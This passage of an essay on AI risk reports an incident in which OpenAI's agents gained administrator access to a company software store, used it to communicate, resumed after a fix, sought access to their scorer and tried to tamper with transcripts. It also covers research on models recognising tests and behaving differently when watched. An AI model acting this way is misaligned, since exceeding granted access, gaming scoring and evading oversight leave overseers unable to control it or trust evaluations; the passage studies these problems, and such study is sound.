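The argument from a single critical try rests on a contrast between harmless systems, which people can test, and dangerous ones, which they can't. OpenAI's agents were between the two. They had working credentials to a real company, so this was a better test than Bob's time as mock dictator, and people survived the failure. Developers can now learn from what models do with real opportunities to cause harm, but no one has yet observed a model with a realistic chance of disempowering humanity.

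The incident also shows how correcting mistakes step by step can go wrong. Agents had gained administrator access to the software store by 26 June. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI paused some evaluations, addressed the vulnerability behind that access and switched to a fresh copy of the store, which erased the existing messages. OpenAI allowed experiments to restart on 7 July. By the following afternoon, agents were again using the store to communicate, so fixing the software had not changed what they were inclined to do.

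Cotra expects leading agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company within about six months of the report. She also fears that later warnings will be less clear, because agents that tried to fool human investigators would leave less evidence. Unlike most claims in this dispute, her forecast has a date, but if the agents hide well, it will be hard to check.

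Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a broader pattern, or what the agents would have done in other circumstances. A theory of which properties persist would need this information. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants the companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, including how the motives arose, ideally with independent researchers.

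### Models that recognise tests

Anyone who extrapolates from experiments assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham, Giles Edkins and colleagues asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the human baseline. Models have improved a lot since, so these figures are probably out of date.

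A model can behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the model's reasoning often included references to being tested, and they found that this awareness made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to ordinary use.

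Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of real cases but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, its measured rate is 0.2 per cent. If a later model behaves the same in real use but recognises 99 per cent of tests, its measured rate is 0.01 per cent, which looks like a twentyfold improvement. Running more tests of the same kind would not reveal that the two models behave the same in use.

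OpenAI's agents misbehaved even though they knew they were being scored, and they spent much of their effort working out how the scoring worked. The analysis tagged 97 of the 100 agents as wanting information about the scorer or access to it. At least 20 per cent of the agents in the dataset clearly wanted to tamper with their transcripts, and about 50 per cent did under looser criteria. Investigators could follow the agents' plans because the agents seemed not to expect the scorer to read their reasoning. A model that expected people to read its reasoning might reveal much less.

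If linear maps can recover a model's estimate of the probability that it is being tested, experimenters could try to correct for the effect of that estimate on its behaviour. They could plot misbehaviour against the estimate and extend the curve to zero, where the model treats its actions as certainly real. But a model that is good at recognising tests would produce very few measurements near zero, so the result would depend mostly on the curve's assumed shape.
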